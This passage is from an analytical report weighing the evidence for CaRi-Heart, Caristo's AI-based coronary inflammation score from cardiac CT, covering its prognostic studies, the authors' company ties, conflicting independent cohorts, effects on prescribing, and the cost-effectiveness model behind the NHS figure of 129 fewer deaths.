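| 0 | 8,561 | 89 (1.0%) | 380 (4.4%) |
| 1 to 99 | 5,963 | 138 (2.3%) | 493 (8.3%) |
| 100 or more | About 4,500 | 309 (about 7%) | 854 (about 19%) |

Weber's article attributes 227 deaths (42%) to patients with scores above 100. It must have meant below 100, because Caristo Diagnostics' *Caristo's CaRi-Heart FAI-Score Demonstrates Superior Prognostic Capability in Landmark Study* (2026) reports that 42% of deaths were in patients with scores under 100.

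Caristo presents the 42% figure as evidence that supposedly low-risk patients account for a large share of deaths, but this group also includes about three-quarters of the patients. Calcium scores separated patients by risk rather well. People who scored 100 or more were six to seven times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease as people who scored zero. This comparison, like the largest ORFAN ratios, is not separately adjusted for age.

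Caristo reports that patients in the zero-calcium group with very high coronary inflammation had a 14.1-fold higher risk of cardiovascular death. Among patients with neither calcified nor non-calcified plaque, very high inflammation was associated with a 10.4-fold higher risk. The company's release gives no confidence interval for either figure and no death count for the second. It also doesn't define the comparison group, but an earlier conference version of the analysis compared the top tenth of FAI-Scores with the bottom quarter.

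An earlier ORFAN result shows how uncertain such ratios can be. Healio (2023) reported data that Antoniades presented on people with no plaque or calcium, who made up 32% of that cohort. Those in the top quarter of FAI-Scores around the left anterior descending artery had 11.6 times the cardiac death rate of those in the bottom quarter, with a confidence interval of 3.51 to 38.21. The link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the data are compatible with anything from a 4-fold to a 35-fold difference.

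Caristo also states that, among zero-calcium patients who later died, the FAI-Score "correctly reclassified nearly half" as high or very high risk. To judge this, a doctor would need to know what share of the survivors the score put in the same categories. Catching nearly half of the deaths would be a useful improvement on chance if the score flagged a quarter of the survivors, but no better than chance if it flagged half. Either way, more than half of the patients who died had scores that would have left them in a lower category.

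The title of Weber's article overstates the results of the study it describes. According to the article, adding the FAI-Score to the calcium score improved the predictions. A doctor can conclude that the two scores together predict better than the calcium score alone, but not that inflammation is more informative than calcium.

### What a 14-fold ratio means for a patient

The counts allow a rough estimate of absolute risk. Among 8,600 people with a calcium score of zero, 89 die of cardiovascular disease over about seven years. The estimate assumes that the 14.1-fold ratio compares the top tenth with the bottom quarter. It also uses an invented figure, that people in the middle die at four times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. The deaths would then divide as follows.

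| FAI-Score | People | Cardiovascular deaths | Risk over about 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 2,150 | 5 | 0.24% |
| Middle | 5,590 | 54 | 1.0% |
| Top tenth | 860 | 30 | 3.4% |

The 14-fold ratio compares a risk of about 1 in 30 in the top tenth of scores with about 1 in 400 in the bottom quarter. About 830 of the 860 people with the highest scores would not die of cardiovascular disease in that time. The risk in the top tenth would be 4.0% if the middle group's rate were three times that of the bottom quarter instead of four, and 3.0% if it were five times.

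With only five deaths in the comparison group, the confidence interval around 14.1 would run from about 5 to 36, similar in width to the interval Healio reported.

If a drug prevented a quarter of cardiovascular deaths (another invented figure), the estimate implies that doctors would have to treat about 120 people in the top tenth for seven years to prevent one death, compared with about 1,650 in the bottom quarter. The score would help doctors choose between these groups, even though most people in either would gain nothing from the drug.

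A risk of 3.4% becomes about 4% over eight years, which is below the 5% threshold for "high" risk in the older version of CaRi-Heart. But that version's percentile rule could still place a patient with no calcium and a 4% risk in the "very high" risk category.

### Scans without dye

The main new feature of the *JAMA Cardiology* study was an algorithm that calculates an FAI-Score from the plain scan used for calcium scoring. The researchers developed it on 6,818 patients and tested it on the 19,110. Weber reports that it predicted outcomes about as well as the CCTA version.

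An abstract that the group presented in July gives separate figures for CCTA and the scan without dye. As Hall reported in *Study* (2026), it covered 19,092 patients with a median follow-up of 6.7 years. Among those with a calcium score below 10, 127 (1.2%) died of cardiovascular disease. Patients in the top tenth of FAI-Scores had about 13 times the death rate of those in the bottom quarter when the scores came from CCTA, and about 8 times when they came from the scan without dye. Caristo's figure of 14.1 is close to the CCTA result, which suggests that it also comes from CCTA.

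The group addressed the same question in an August talk at the European Society of Cardiology's congress, *Coronary inflammation quantified on contrast and non-contrast cardiac CT* (2026). The July abstract and the November paper almost certainly describe nearly the same patients, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The plain-scan result is relevant to the doubt Wu and colleagues raised about contrast dye. If the score still predicts death without dye, dye cannot be the whole source of the signal. However, the algorithm may have learned other signs of age or illness from the images.

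US doctors cannot currently use this version. Caristo calls it investigational, and CaRi-Heart is authorized for use with CCTA. It could become very important later, because people without symptoms are far more likely to have calcium scans than CCTAs. Kenneth Chan, the lead author, told Hall that it might suit screening because the plain scan costs less and needs no injection.

### People without standard risk factors

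Another ORFAN analysis, so far published only as a conference abstract, looked at people with none of the standard modifiable risk factors: diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, smoking and obesity. It covered 73,689 patients, 13,294 of whom had none of these, according to HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπορεί να προβλέψει ένα έμφραγμα χρόνια πριν συμβεί;*. Hall (2026) reported in *What CCTA-Based AI Detection of Coronary Inflammation May Reveal About Patients* that people in that group with high FAI-Scores had over 12 times the cardiovascular death rate.

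Caristo Diagnostics' *New Data at ESC Congress 2026 Validate Caristo's FAI-Score Biomarker* (2026) adds that the score's predictive value was strongest in people without risk factors. Because their risk is low to begin with, a larger ratio does not necessarily mean more preventable deaths. The FAI-Score also includes age, the most obvious remaining difference between people who have no other risk factors. None of these reports gives the number of deaths, so the absolute risk is unknown.

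### Does the fat add to a measurement of plaque?

Plaque is a harder comparison for CaRi-Heart than calcium, because any CCTA that can measure the fat can also show the plaque. ORFAN's adjusted results account for how severely the arteries had narrowed, but this is a crude summary of plaque, since two patients with the same narrowing can have very different amounts and types of it.

According to the title of another July abstract, by Ikboljon Sobirov, AI measurements of calcified and non-calcified plaque also predict cardiovascular events over 10 years in 80,381 cases. Caristo's announcement gave no hazard ratio or C-statistic for these measurements, so their performance can't yet be compared with the FAI-Score's.

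Some evidence suggests that the fat measurement adds to plaque measurements. In CRISP-CT, the FAI improved a model that already included several high-risk plaque features. Caristo reports that the FAI-Score added predictive information beyond non-calcified plaque in the *JAMA Cardiology* study, and the 10.4-fold ratio comes from people whose scans showed no plaque. In ORFAN, adjusting CaRi-Heart Risk for plaque volume made little difference to its performance in patients with obstructive disease, although the model already contained a plaque index.

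The scoping review *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* describes a contrary result from the RAPID-CTCA trial. Among patients with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina, the CT attenuation of pericoronary fat did not improve predictions once researchers knew how much low-density plaque each person had. These patients had come to hospital as emergencies, unlike most of the people in ORFAN. The trial also measured the fat's attenuation rather than Caristo's corrected score, so its result weakens the case for measuring the fat but doesn't show whether the FAI-Score would have done better.

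## Do researchers outside the Oxford group find the same?

The studies that link CaRi-Heart to later deaths come from one research group, and several of its members have a financial stake in the product. Researchers without such ties have published many studies of pericoronary fat, but most of these studies used other software to take raw measurements of the fat, and their results conflict.

### Who produced the main evidence

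The 2024 ORFAN paper by Chan and colleagues has 41 authors. Eleven of them declared ties to Caristo:

| Tie to Caristo | Authors |
|---|---|
| Founder, shareholder and director | Charalambos Antoniades, Keith Channon, Stefan Neubauer |
| Employee | Muhammad Siddique, Yogesh Sohan, Pete Tomlins |
| Stock options | Evangelos Oikonomou |
| Inventor on a patent licensed to the company | Antoniades, Channon, Neubauer, Alexios Antonopoulos |
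| Consulting fees | Channon, Ron Blankstein, Edward Nicol |
| Advisory board | Milind Desai |

A twelfth author, Cheerag Shirodaria, is listed with a Caristo affiliation but does not appear in the declarations. According to the paper, Shirodaria and Antoniades raised the money for the image and data analysis. Antoniades also directed the project and helped write the report. The other 29 authors, including the two lead authors, declared no tie to the company.

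The British Heart Foundation, the National Health Service, other British public bodies and the European Union funded the study, and the paper states that they had no role in the design, analysis or writing. Caristo is not listed as a funder, but it provided the system through which hospitals sent their scans to Oxford.

The early research and the company involved some of the same people. According to a University of Oxford announcement, Antoniades invented the FAI technology, led the CRISP-CT study and founded Caristo, which launched shortly after *The Lancet* published that study in 2018. The 2021 paper on the risk model had 18 authors, nine of whom were employees or founders of the company.

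None of this makes the results wrong. The ORFAN team finalized its scores before linking them to the deaths, and the data on deaths came from national records that Caristo does not control. But people with a stake in the product chose which comparisons to make and which to put in the summary, so confirmation by outside researchers matters a lot.

### Is the Oxford research "independent"?

In August 2026, Caristo Diagnostics announced "new independent University of Oxford-led research" on the FAI-Score, drawn from ORFAN. In the same release, Caristo quotes Antoniades as principal investigator of a related ORFAN study and gives his university title, but does not mention that he co-founded the company. Chan, who presented the FAI-Score data, had declared no competing interests in 2024. But Antoniades, who is also a shareholder and director of Caristo, leads the ORFAN registry project, so the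 project is not independent of the company in the ordinary sense.

The company used "independent" differently in its announcement of the FDA authorization, carried by HMP Global Learning Network. The announcement described CaRi-Heart as "validated in large independent populations". That description is fair if "independent" means that the patients' data had not gone into the model, since the ORFAN patients were new to it, but it doesn't identify who did the validation. The announcement also quotes Blankstein's praise for the product without mentioning the consulting fees declared in the ORFAN paper.

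### A small Dutch study of Caristo's own score

One group outside Oxford has tried the commercial product on its own patients. *Perivascular fat attenuation index (FAI) on computed tomography coronary angiography reclassifies individual cardiovascular risk estimation* (Coerkamp, Verpalen and colleagues, 2024) started with 200 people who had a CCTA at an Amsterdam hospital in early 2022. Of the 113 who were eligible, the researchers picked the 50 with the highest 10-year risk according to U-Prevent, a European risk calculator. Caristo analyzed the scans for free, and the researchers declared no conflict of interest.

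CaRi-Heart put 31 of the 50 patients (62%) in a different risk category from U-Prevent, 11 higher and 20 lower. The study's design would produce many changes even if the fat carried no information. The researchers compared an eight-year risk of cardiac death with a 10-year risk that they describe as cardiovascular mortality. SCORE2, one of the formulas inside U-Prevent, actually predicts non-fatal heart attacks and strokes as well as deaths, so its percentages ought to be higher. Choosing the 50 patients with the highest U-Prevent scores also makes downgrades more likely, because some of those scores will be too high by chance. Coerkamp and colleagues suggest that their selection may explain the downgrades.

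Reclassification is only useful if the new category is more accurate, and this study was far too small to show whether it was. Over about two years, 3 of the 17 patients with a high FAI-Score (17.6%) and 4 of the 33 others (12.1%) had an event, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.677). Events included stent procedures and bypass surgery. Nobody died, so the study could not test predictions of death.

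The patients with high scores had more calcium. Thirteen of the 17 had a calcium score of 100 or more, compared with 12 of the other 33. That fits the idea that inflammation drives plaque, but it also means part of what the score picked up was visible on an ordinary scan.

### Cohorts that measured the raw fat

The clearest negative result comes from Turku in Finland. Van Rosendael, Kamperidis and colleagues (2024), in *Pericoronary adipose tissue for predicting long-term outcomes*, followed 483 patients for a median of 9.5 years, all with plaque in at least one main artery. They used software from another company, Medis, to measure the fat around 1,561 plaques. During follow-up, 88 patients died, had a heart attack or developed unstable angina.

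The fat did not predict these events. Averaged over all of a patient's plaques, it measured -72.4 HU in people who had an event and -70.9 HU in people who did not, a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction to the one expected. Measuring the fat only at the most severe narrowing, or only at the plaque with the highest fat value, did not predict events either. There was no positive link before or after adjusting for age, sex, risk factors, the volume and number of plaques, and the degree of narrowing. Plaque volume, by contrast, was nearly twice as high in the patients who had events (median 270 mm³ against 140 mm³).

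ICONIC, an international study, compared people who later had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) with controls matched for risk factors and coronary disease. *Pericoronary Adipose Tissue Attenuation in Patients with Future Acute Coronary Syndromes* (2025) reports little difference between the groups in the attenuation of fat around the coronary arteries. After adjustment for plaque, attenuation was still linked to later acute coronary syndrome, with a hazard ratio of 1.015 (1.001 to 1.028). The ICONIC researchers call this a small biologic effect and conclude that the measure may not be useful as a single marker.

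Other cohorts are more favorable. *Pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation, low-attenuation plaque burden and 5-year risk* (Tzolos, Williams and colleagues, 2022) used patients from the Scottish SCOT-HEART trial and concluded that the fat around the coronary arteries and low-density plaque each add to the prediction of fatal or non-fatal heart attacks. Nicol, who declared consulting fees from Caristo in the ORFAN paper, was a co-author. A Dutch study by van Diemen, Bom and colleagues, *Prognostic value of RCA pericoronary adipose tissue CT-attenuation beyond high-risk plaques*, was also favorable. According to van Rosendael and colleagues, it found that the fat around the right coronary artery predicted events less strongly than plaque or poor blood flow did, but still added some predictive value to both.

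van Rosendael and colleagues also cite two more negative studies. Wen and colleagues (2023) found that in patients with acute chest pain, the fat added nothing to the CAD-RADS grading of narrowing. Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) found no link with events in any of the three main arteries among patients referred for an invasive angiogram. The title of a third paper in their reference list, by Bengs and colleagues (2021), states that the measure added no prognostic value to a blood-flow scan and a calcium score. The RAPID-CTCA trial, mentioned in the previous section, makes a fourth.

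A Lithuanian study of 772 people had mixed results. In *Pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation as a marker of global coronary inflammation*, Dvinelis, Sakalauske and colleagues (2026) found a link between a patient's fat values and MACE, but the C-statistic was below 0.60. The fat around a particular plaque did not independently predict events.

### What the meta-analyses add

*Correlation Between Fat Attenuation Index and Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies with 10,224 patients. In the 12 studies that compared patients with high and low FAI, the high group had 2.77 times the rate of events (2.22 to 3.46). ORFAN supplied a third of all the patients but is not among these 12, so most of this evidence comes from outside the Oxford group. But the 12 studies include only about 2,600 people, and some were of patients very different from those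 CaRi-Heart is intended for, such as heart transplant recipients. The definition of "high" also varied between studies.

The pooled hazard ratio of 2.77 is probably somewhat inflated. Tan and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals are less likely to print small studies with disappointing results. They applied a standard correction that estimates the missing studies and adds them back. The paper reports the corrected result as a logarithm of 2.586 and concludes that the original figure may have been too low. But a logarithm of 2.586 would mean a hazard ratio of 13, which is not believable as a correction to 2.77. The 2.586 is almost certainly the hazard ratio itself, in which case the correction lowers the estimate slightly, to 2.59.

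A second result, a 15% higher risk for each extra HU, is best ignored because Tan and colleagues seem to have averaged the ratios from seven studies without accounting for their different units. One study reported its ratio per 10 HU. Another, ORFAN, reported ratios per standard deviation of the FAI-Score, which isn't measured in HU.

The search also missed a good number of studies because it used the phrase "fat attenuation index", while many outside groups write "pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation". It missed the Finnish study and those by Wen and Bengs, but also the favorable ones by Tzolos and van Diemen, so it is hard to say which way the omissions bias the result.

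An earlier meta-analysis by Sagris, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), *Pericoronary fat attenuation index*, found that the fat around unstable plaques averaged 4.5 HU higher than around stable ones. The researchers gave addresses in Athens, but their work may not be independent of the Oxford group because Antonopoulos is a co-inventor on one of the patents licensed to Caristo.

The disagreement is easier to see when the results are in the same unit. CRISP-CT reported its ratios for a difference of about 8.6 HU, so the table rescales the others to match. The rescaled ICONIC figure is correct only if the original ratio is per HU.

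| Study | Outcome | Hazard ratio for fat 8.6 HU higher |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP-CT, Erlangen | Cardiac death | 2.15 (1.33 to 3.48) |
| CRISP-CT, Cleveland | Cardiac death | 2.06 (1.50 to 2.83) |
| Tan and colleagues, right coronary artery, three studies | MACE | 1.65 (1.40 to 1.94) |
| ICONIC | Acute coronary syndrome | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.27) |
| van Rosendael and colleagues, average of all plaques | Death, heart attack or unstable angina | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.07) |

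The outcomes differ, which may matter. In CRISP-CT, the FAI predicted cardiac deaths better than other deaths, but the Finnish researchers had no data on causes of death, so they had to count all deaths. Still, their interval is hard to reconcile with anything close to a doubling.

### Does a null result with raw fat count against the FAI-Score?

Caristo can reasonably argue that none of these negative studies tested its product. Raw values shift with tube voltage, body size and the other factors that the FAI-Score is meant to correct for, and this kind of random error makes any real link look weaker. If half of the variation between patients' readings were noise, a true hazard ratio of 2 would appear as about 1.4. The Finnish group lacked full details of its scan settings and could not adjust for them. Van Rosendael and colleagues themselves suggest that the Oxford algorithm's corrections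 might explain why CRISP-CT and ORFAN succeeded.

The choice of where to measure may also have hurt the Finnish group's results. Fat values fell from -68 HU around plaques near the start of an artery to -77 HU around the most distant ones, so a patient's average depended partly on where the plaques were. CaRi-Heart avoids this by always using the first part of the artery. But when van Rosendael and colleagues looked only at plaques near the start, fat values were again slightly *lower* in patients who had events.

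Coerkamp and colleagues report that average FAI values in the Dutch data did not differ between their high and low groups, even though they had defined those groups by FAI-Score percentiles. This may mean that the corrections make a large difference, but the evidence is weak because one group had only 17 patients.

This defense is limited, because CRISP-CT also reported the FAI in HU, adjusting for tube voltage in the statistics, and found a doubling. If the measure was good enough to find that in Erlangen and Cleveland, it should have shown something in Turku. The highest upper limit among the three Finnish analyses is a ratio of 1.23 for the same 8.6 HU. To shrink a ratio of 2 that far, noise would have to make up about 70% of the variation, which seems unlikely because every patient in Turku was scanned at one hospital on one of two scanner models from the same manufacturer.

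The FAI-Score might also succeed where raw fat fails simply because it includes age and sex.

The Finnish study excluded everyone without plaque, so it did not test one of Caristo's main claims, that the fat can identify danger in people whose arteries look clean. Van Rosendael and colleagues also suggest that the fat may change only shortly before an event. If so, the biological explanation could still be right, and the timing would fit the many early deaths among ORFAN patients with high scores, but it would be a problem for a product that forecasts 10 years ahead.

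### Checking a score that only Caristo can calculate

Chan and colleagues describe the FAI-Score as the output of "a proprietary algorithm", but independent researchers could still test whether it predicts deaths. A hospital with old scans and long follow-up could send the images to Caristo, withhold the outcomes, and compare them with the scores it gets back. Coerkamp and colleagues did much the same on a very small scale. The Turku cohort would be a good candidate because it has nearly 10 years of follow-up and its raw fat values have already been measured.

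Outside researchers can't find out why the score works. Without the formula, they can't remove age from the score and test what remains, or check how a change of tube voltage affects the result. They also need the company's cooperation for every scan, and findings for version 2.5 may not hold for the version sold in the United States.

Other researchers could also reanalyze the Oxford data, but they would need individual patient records to refit the models with age as a separate factor or with a different comparison group. According to the ORFAN paper, only aggregated data are available, on reasonable request to Antoniades, and a study committee reviews each request.

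The most informative study would have an outside group compare the raw FAI and the FAI-Score in the same patients, adjusting both models for age, sex and measured plaque volume. If the FAI-Score still predicted deaths and the raw value did not, the corrections would explain the difference.

### Women, ethnic groups and American patients

Women made up 44% of the 3,393 ORFAN patients in whom the researchers tested CaRi-Heart, enough for a separate analysis, but the main text of the paper does not give one. Dvinelis and colleagues found higher raw fat values in men than in women, so a single cutoff in HU would flag more men. Caristo's percentiles avoid this problem by comparing women with women, but they don't show that a woman at the 90th percentile faces the same increase in risk as a man at the 90th.

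The numbers are much smaller for ethnic groups. The ORFAN test group was 77% White, 8% Asian and 3% Black. At the average death rate, about 28 of the 279 Asian patients and 10 of the 100 Black patients would have died of cardiac causes, too few deaths to tell whether the predictions are accurate for either group. The main text reports no results by ethnicity. The wider cohort may represent the UK population, as Chan and colleagues say, but a representative sample can still include too few people from a minority to test a model on them.

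East Asian patients are better represented in research on the raw measure. Of the 22 studies that Tan and colleagues pooled, 16 came from China or Japan, with 5,845 patients between them. *Evaluating Pericoronary Adipose Tissue Attenuation to Predict Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a study from four Japanese hospitals, nevertheless cited a lack of data on Asian patients as its reason for being done. Little of this research applies to CaRi-Heart's percentages, which depend on Caristo's own score and on a baseline death rate taken from somewhere else.

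The eight-year model was trained on patients at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio but tested on new patients in Germany and Britain. No published study seems to have compared CaRi-Heart's predictions with later deaths in a second American group. Patients at a major referral hospital may not resemble those at community clinics elsewhere in the country.

Biograph, a company that offers preventive health checks, has partnered with Caristo on a US study of people without symptoms. AuntMinnie's *Biograph and Caristo advance coronary inflammation study in U.S* describes it as the software's first research use in such people in the country. The study will examine whether measuring inflammation and plaque together can detect early heart disease. Because Caristo is a partner, this study won't be independent either.

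## Does the result change treatment, and do patients live longer?

CaRi-Heart can save lives only if doctors treat patients differently after seeing the result and the extra treatment works in those patients. Doctors seem to prescribe more. It is less certain that the drugs work as well as expected in people picked out by this test, and no published study has compared death rates with and without the test.

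### How often doctors changed their plans

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 744 patients that Chan and colleagues reported alongside the ORFAN results. According to NICE's *Review decision* (2025), the patients had a CCTA in 2021 or 2022 at NHS trusts in Oxford, Milton Keynes, Leicester and Wolverhampton. Their doctors first recorded a treatment plan using the usual information, including the scan and QRISK3, then received the CaRi-Heart report and recorded how it had changed the plan.

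Doctors changed the treatment plan for 45% of patients. They recommended a new statin for 24%, a higher statin dose for 13%, and other drugs for 8%, mostly colchicine, an anti-inflammatory gout medicine.

The survey had no control group. Some doctors may have changed their minds because someone asked them to look at the case again, or because they knew the survey was about a new test. The researchers could have measured this by asking half of the doctors to reconsider without a CaRi-Heart report. The survey also doesn't show how many patients took the drug or were still taking it a year later, because it counted recommendations.

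A smaller study gives a rough idea of how much reviewing a case a second time affects treatment by itself. *Coronary inflammation and AI-Risk scores from cardiovascular computed tomography* (Henry, Black and colleagues, 2025) used much the same method with 164 patients in Jersey whose health insurance covered the test. Doctors changed the plan for 54 of them (33%), always by starting a statin or raising the dose. They increased treatment for only 5 of the 85 patients (6%) whom CaRi-Heart put in its lowest category, compared with 49 of the other 79 (62%). If a second review alone often led doctors to change the plan, more of the low-risk patients should have had a change too, although a reassuring result may have discouraged some changes.

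In the Jersey data, CaRi-Heart classed 79 patients as high or very high risk, but only 22 patients had an estimated eight-year risk of cardiac death above 5%. At least 57 must therefore have reached those categories through the percentile rule for the FAI-Score. Doctors increased treatment for 49 patients in those categories, so at least 27 of the increases went to people whose estimated risk was 5% or less.

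Neither study reports that any doctor stopped or reduced a drug. In Jersey, CaRi-Heart put 39 patients in a lower risk category than QRISK3 had, but the researchers planned to record only increases in treatment. So there is no evidence yet that the test helps anyone avoid unnecessary medicine.

To check whether CaRi-Heart only makes up for doctors who neglect existing guidelines, Oxford researchers studied 1,214 patients at four NHS hospitals. They compared CaRi-Heart's categories with the treatment each patient would have had if doctors had fully followed NICE's guidelines. *Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation* reports that 39% of patients would have started or increased treatment beyond what the guidelines recommend. This figure appears to be a calculation rather than a count of what doctors did.

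NHS England has since funded a pilot at the four trusts in the survey and one in Liverpool. About half of more than 1,600 patients started a statin or had their dose raised, according to LBC. There is no comparison group in the published accounts. According to NICE, the pilot trusts use an algorithm that links CaRi-Heart results to treatment, so the figure partly measures whether doctors followed the algorithm.

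The pilot eases one doubt about the older survey. In December 2023, NICE told doctors not to rule out a statin just because a patient's QRISK3 score was below 10%, if the patient wanted one or the score might be too low. Nearly 900,000 more people in England received a statin or ezetimibe, another cholesterol drug, in 2023–24 than in the year before. NICE expected this increase to leave less treatment for CaRi-Heart to change. The pilot suggests there is still plenty to change, at least where doctors have a protocol for acting on the test result.

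### Do the extra drugs suit these patients?

Most of the changes involved statins, and the case for prescribing them is fairly strong. NICE's committee noted evidence that statins may benefit everyone, with or without coronary artery disease, so it is reasonable to prescribe one to a patient with a high score. But a patient with a low score might benefit too, which makes the score less important.

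Starting a statin lowers LDL cholesterol far more than raising the dose does. The cost-effectiveness paper uses trial figures showing that 40 mg of atorvastatin lowers LDL by 48% and 80 mg lowers it by 53%. For a patient who begins at 3.7 mmol/L, the first 40 mg lowers LDL by about 1.8 mmol/L and the next 40 mg by only about 0.2 more. The 13% of surveyed patients whose dose was raised therefore probably benefited much less than the 24% who started a statin.

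A statin's benefit is harder to estimate when a patient's risk looks high because of the fat measurement. If a high score partly reflects age, frailty or early heart failure, a statin will prevent a smaller share of the deaths than if inflamed plaque were the cause. A trial could settle this by giving a statin or a placebo to people with high and low scores. When NICE first assessed CaRi-Heart, its reviewers found no studies that had used any measure of coronary inflammation to target treatment.

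If a patient already takes a full dose of a statin, doctors can add ezetimibe or a stronger cholesterol drug, such as a PCSK9 inhibitor. Experts told NICE that better evidence was needed before using the expensive drugs in this group. Doctors can also prescribe aspirin, though it makes serious bleeding more likely.

Colchicine is the most obvious drug to pair with a test of inflammation, but guidelines differ on it. Doctors may consider it under the main American guideline for chronic coronary disease and should consider it under the European one. In Britain, it is not licensed for this use, and NICE does not recommend it. NICE also noted that the 8% of surveyed patients who received additional drugs were already on the maximum statin dose, and that its guidance did not support adding those drugs.

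### What the trials of anti-inflammatory drugs found

Randomized trials have shown that reducing inflammation can prevent heart attacks and strokes in some patients, but the results are mixed. Hoxha and colleagues reviewed these trials in August 2026.

| Trial | Drug | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANTOS | Canakinumab, which blocks the cytokine IL-1β | Earlier heart attack and raised C-reactive protein | Fewer cardiovascular events, but more fatal infections |
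| COLCOT | Colchicine | Heart attack in the past 30 days | Fewer cardiovascular events |
| LoDoCo2 | Colchicine | Chronic coronary disease | Fewer cardiovascular events |
| CLEAR SYNERGY | Colchicine | Heart attack just treated with a stent or similar procedure | No significant reduction |
| ZEUS | Ziltivekimab, which blocks the cytokine IL-6 | Cardiovascular disease, kidney disease and raised inflammation | No reduction (hazard ratio 0.99, 0.88 to 1.11) |

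None of these trials selected patients by coronary inflammation on CT. They enrolled people with known heart disease, and CANTOS and ZEUS also required blood tests showing inflammation. Many people tested with CaRi-Heart have never had a heart attack, and some have no visible plaque. A benefit in LoDoCo2's patients may not carry over to them, especially as their lower risk leaves fewer events to prevent.

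Lowering a marker of inflammation may not lower a patient's risk. In both the CLEAR SYNERGY and ZEUS trials, the drug tested lowered C-reactive protein but did not prevent cardiovascular events. A drug could likewise lower a patient's FAI-Score without making a heart attack less likely.

Even the positive results don't necessarily mean that patients live longer. COLCOT's main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths with heart attacks, strokes and urgent hospital admissions for angina that led to a stent or bypass, so a drug can reduce the total without reducing deaths. In COPS, another trial of colchicine after a heart attack or unstable angina, more patients died in the colchicine group.

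Chan and colleagues argue that a measurement taken beside the coronary arteries could identify the right patients for these drugs better than a blood test can. That is plausible, but Hoxha and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established whether choosing patients by imaging improves their outcomes. They suggest starting with the blood test, which is more accessible, and reserving the FAI for selected patients, particularly in specialist centers or research.

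### No randomized trial of the test itself

Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their findings "set the stage" for randomized trials of treatment. In March 2026, NICE listed two ongoing studies of CaRi-Heart, both in the United States, and described neither as randomized:

- SMART-CCTA-1 will ask doctors to record a recommendation for each of about 300 patients before and after they see the CaRi-Heart analysis, much as the British survey did.
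- CARE-CCTA plans to enroll about 15,000 people at community clinics and examine whether the analysis changes treatment decisions. It should finish in January 2028.

These studies will show whether American doctors act on the result. As NICE describes them, neither aims to find out whether fewer patients die.

A trial to answer that question would have to be large. If 5% of patients under usual care died of cardiac causes during the trial, and CaRi-Heart reduced that by 12%, to 4.4%, researchers would need roughly 39,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than most drug trials enroll, but England performs about 300,000 of these scans a year, so about that many patients are scanned every seven weeks. Follow-up would take several years.

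### How the cost-effectiveness model works

Without such a trial, the estimates of lives saved come from a computer model by Apostolos Tsiachristas of the University of Oxford and colleagues. Their co-authors included Caristo's three founders and several of its employees. The model works as follows:

1. The researchers divided simulated patients into six groups, according to CaRi-Heart's three risk categories and whether the patient had obstructive CAD.
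2. They used the 744-patient survey to estimate how many people in each group would start a statin or take a higher dose because of the result.
3. They lowered those patients' risk by an amount taken from a pooled analysis of 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants.
4. They moved the patients between states such as heart attack, stroke, heart failure and death every three months for 30 years. The rates of cardiac events came from the 3,393 ORFAN patients with long follow-up.
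5. They compared costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) with and without CaRi-Heart. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts for less.

The average patient had 14.09 QALYs with CaRi-Heart and 13.88 without it. The gain of 0.21 equals about 77 days in full health for each person scanned. If the analysis cost £700, the NHS would spend a net £693 more per patient, or £3,244 for each QALY gained. At £300, each QALY gained would cost £1,371. The paper compares these figures with NICE's traditional limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

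NICE questioned the statin effect more directly than any other part of the model. The pooled analysis grouped people by their five-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event, while CaRi-Heart's categories depend on the eight-year risk of cardiac death and the FAI-Score. NICE said it was uncertain whether statins would have the same effect in patients grouped by CaRi-Heart. The paper cites the statin comparison from CRISP-CT in support of treatment, but that comparison was neither randomized nor precise.

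The researchers also assumed that patients would keep taking their statins, although many people stop. They did not allow for later changes in medication, which probably exaggerates the benefit. A 60-year-old who leaves the clinic without a statin today may well start one at 65, when age has raised their QRISK3 score. In the model, that person goes without a statin for the full 30 years, so the estimated benefit of CaRi-Heart includes treatment that the person may well have received later anyway.

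The researchers also assumed that patients have the same risk of a second cardiac event as of a first. The real risk of a second is higher, so the model may underestimate the benefit of preventing the first, and therefore the benefit of using CaRi-Heart.

The QALY totals look too high. Of the 3,393 ORFAN patients, 1,001 died of any cause during follow-up, or about 4% a year. Health economists usually count future years for less than present ones, and the paper reports reducing them by 3.5% a year. With that reduction and ORFAN's death rate, the average patient would have about 12 QALYs even in perfect health, but the model gives 13.88 under usual care. Either the simulated patients live longer than the real ones, or the published totals leave out the reduction. In both cases, the true gain may be smaller than 0.21 QALYs.

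The researchers tested their assumptions by halving the statin effect, which reduced the gain to 0.11 QALYs and raised the cost to £6,592 per QALY. Halving the number of patients whose treatment changed gave almost the same result. When they modelled adding colchicine for very-high-risk patients whose statin treatment had changed, the gain was 0.39 QALYs, nearly double the original estimate. That scenario assumes a further 20% reduction in cardiac events, based on the LoDoCo2 trial, whose patients all had chronic coronary disease.

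CaRi-Heart could be good value even if several of these criticisms are right. At £700, the gain would have to fall to about 0.035 QALYs, a sixth of the estimate, before the cost reached £20,000 per QALY. But the paper compares the test only with usual care. Nearly all of the modeled benefit comes from statins, so it would also be useful to compare the test with offering a statin to every patient who has a CCTA for chest pain, without using CaRi-Heart.

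### Where the figure of 129 deaths comes from

When the NHS approval became public in December 2026, LBC cited "University of Oxford data" in reporting that CaRi-Heart could mean 129 fewer cardiac deaths for every 5,000 people whose scans it analyzes. The number comes from the Tsiachristas model, which simulated 5,000 patients over 30 years. The model also predicted 96 fewer heart attacks, 22 fewer strokes and 68 fewer cases of heart failure.

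The 129 prevented deaths are a 12% reduction, so about 1,075 of the 5,000 people would die of cardiac causes under usual care and about 946 with CaRi-Heart. On these figures, doctors would have to test about 39 people to prevent one cardiac death over 30 years.

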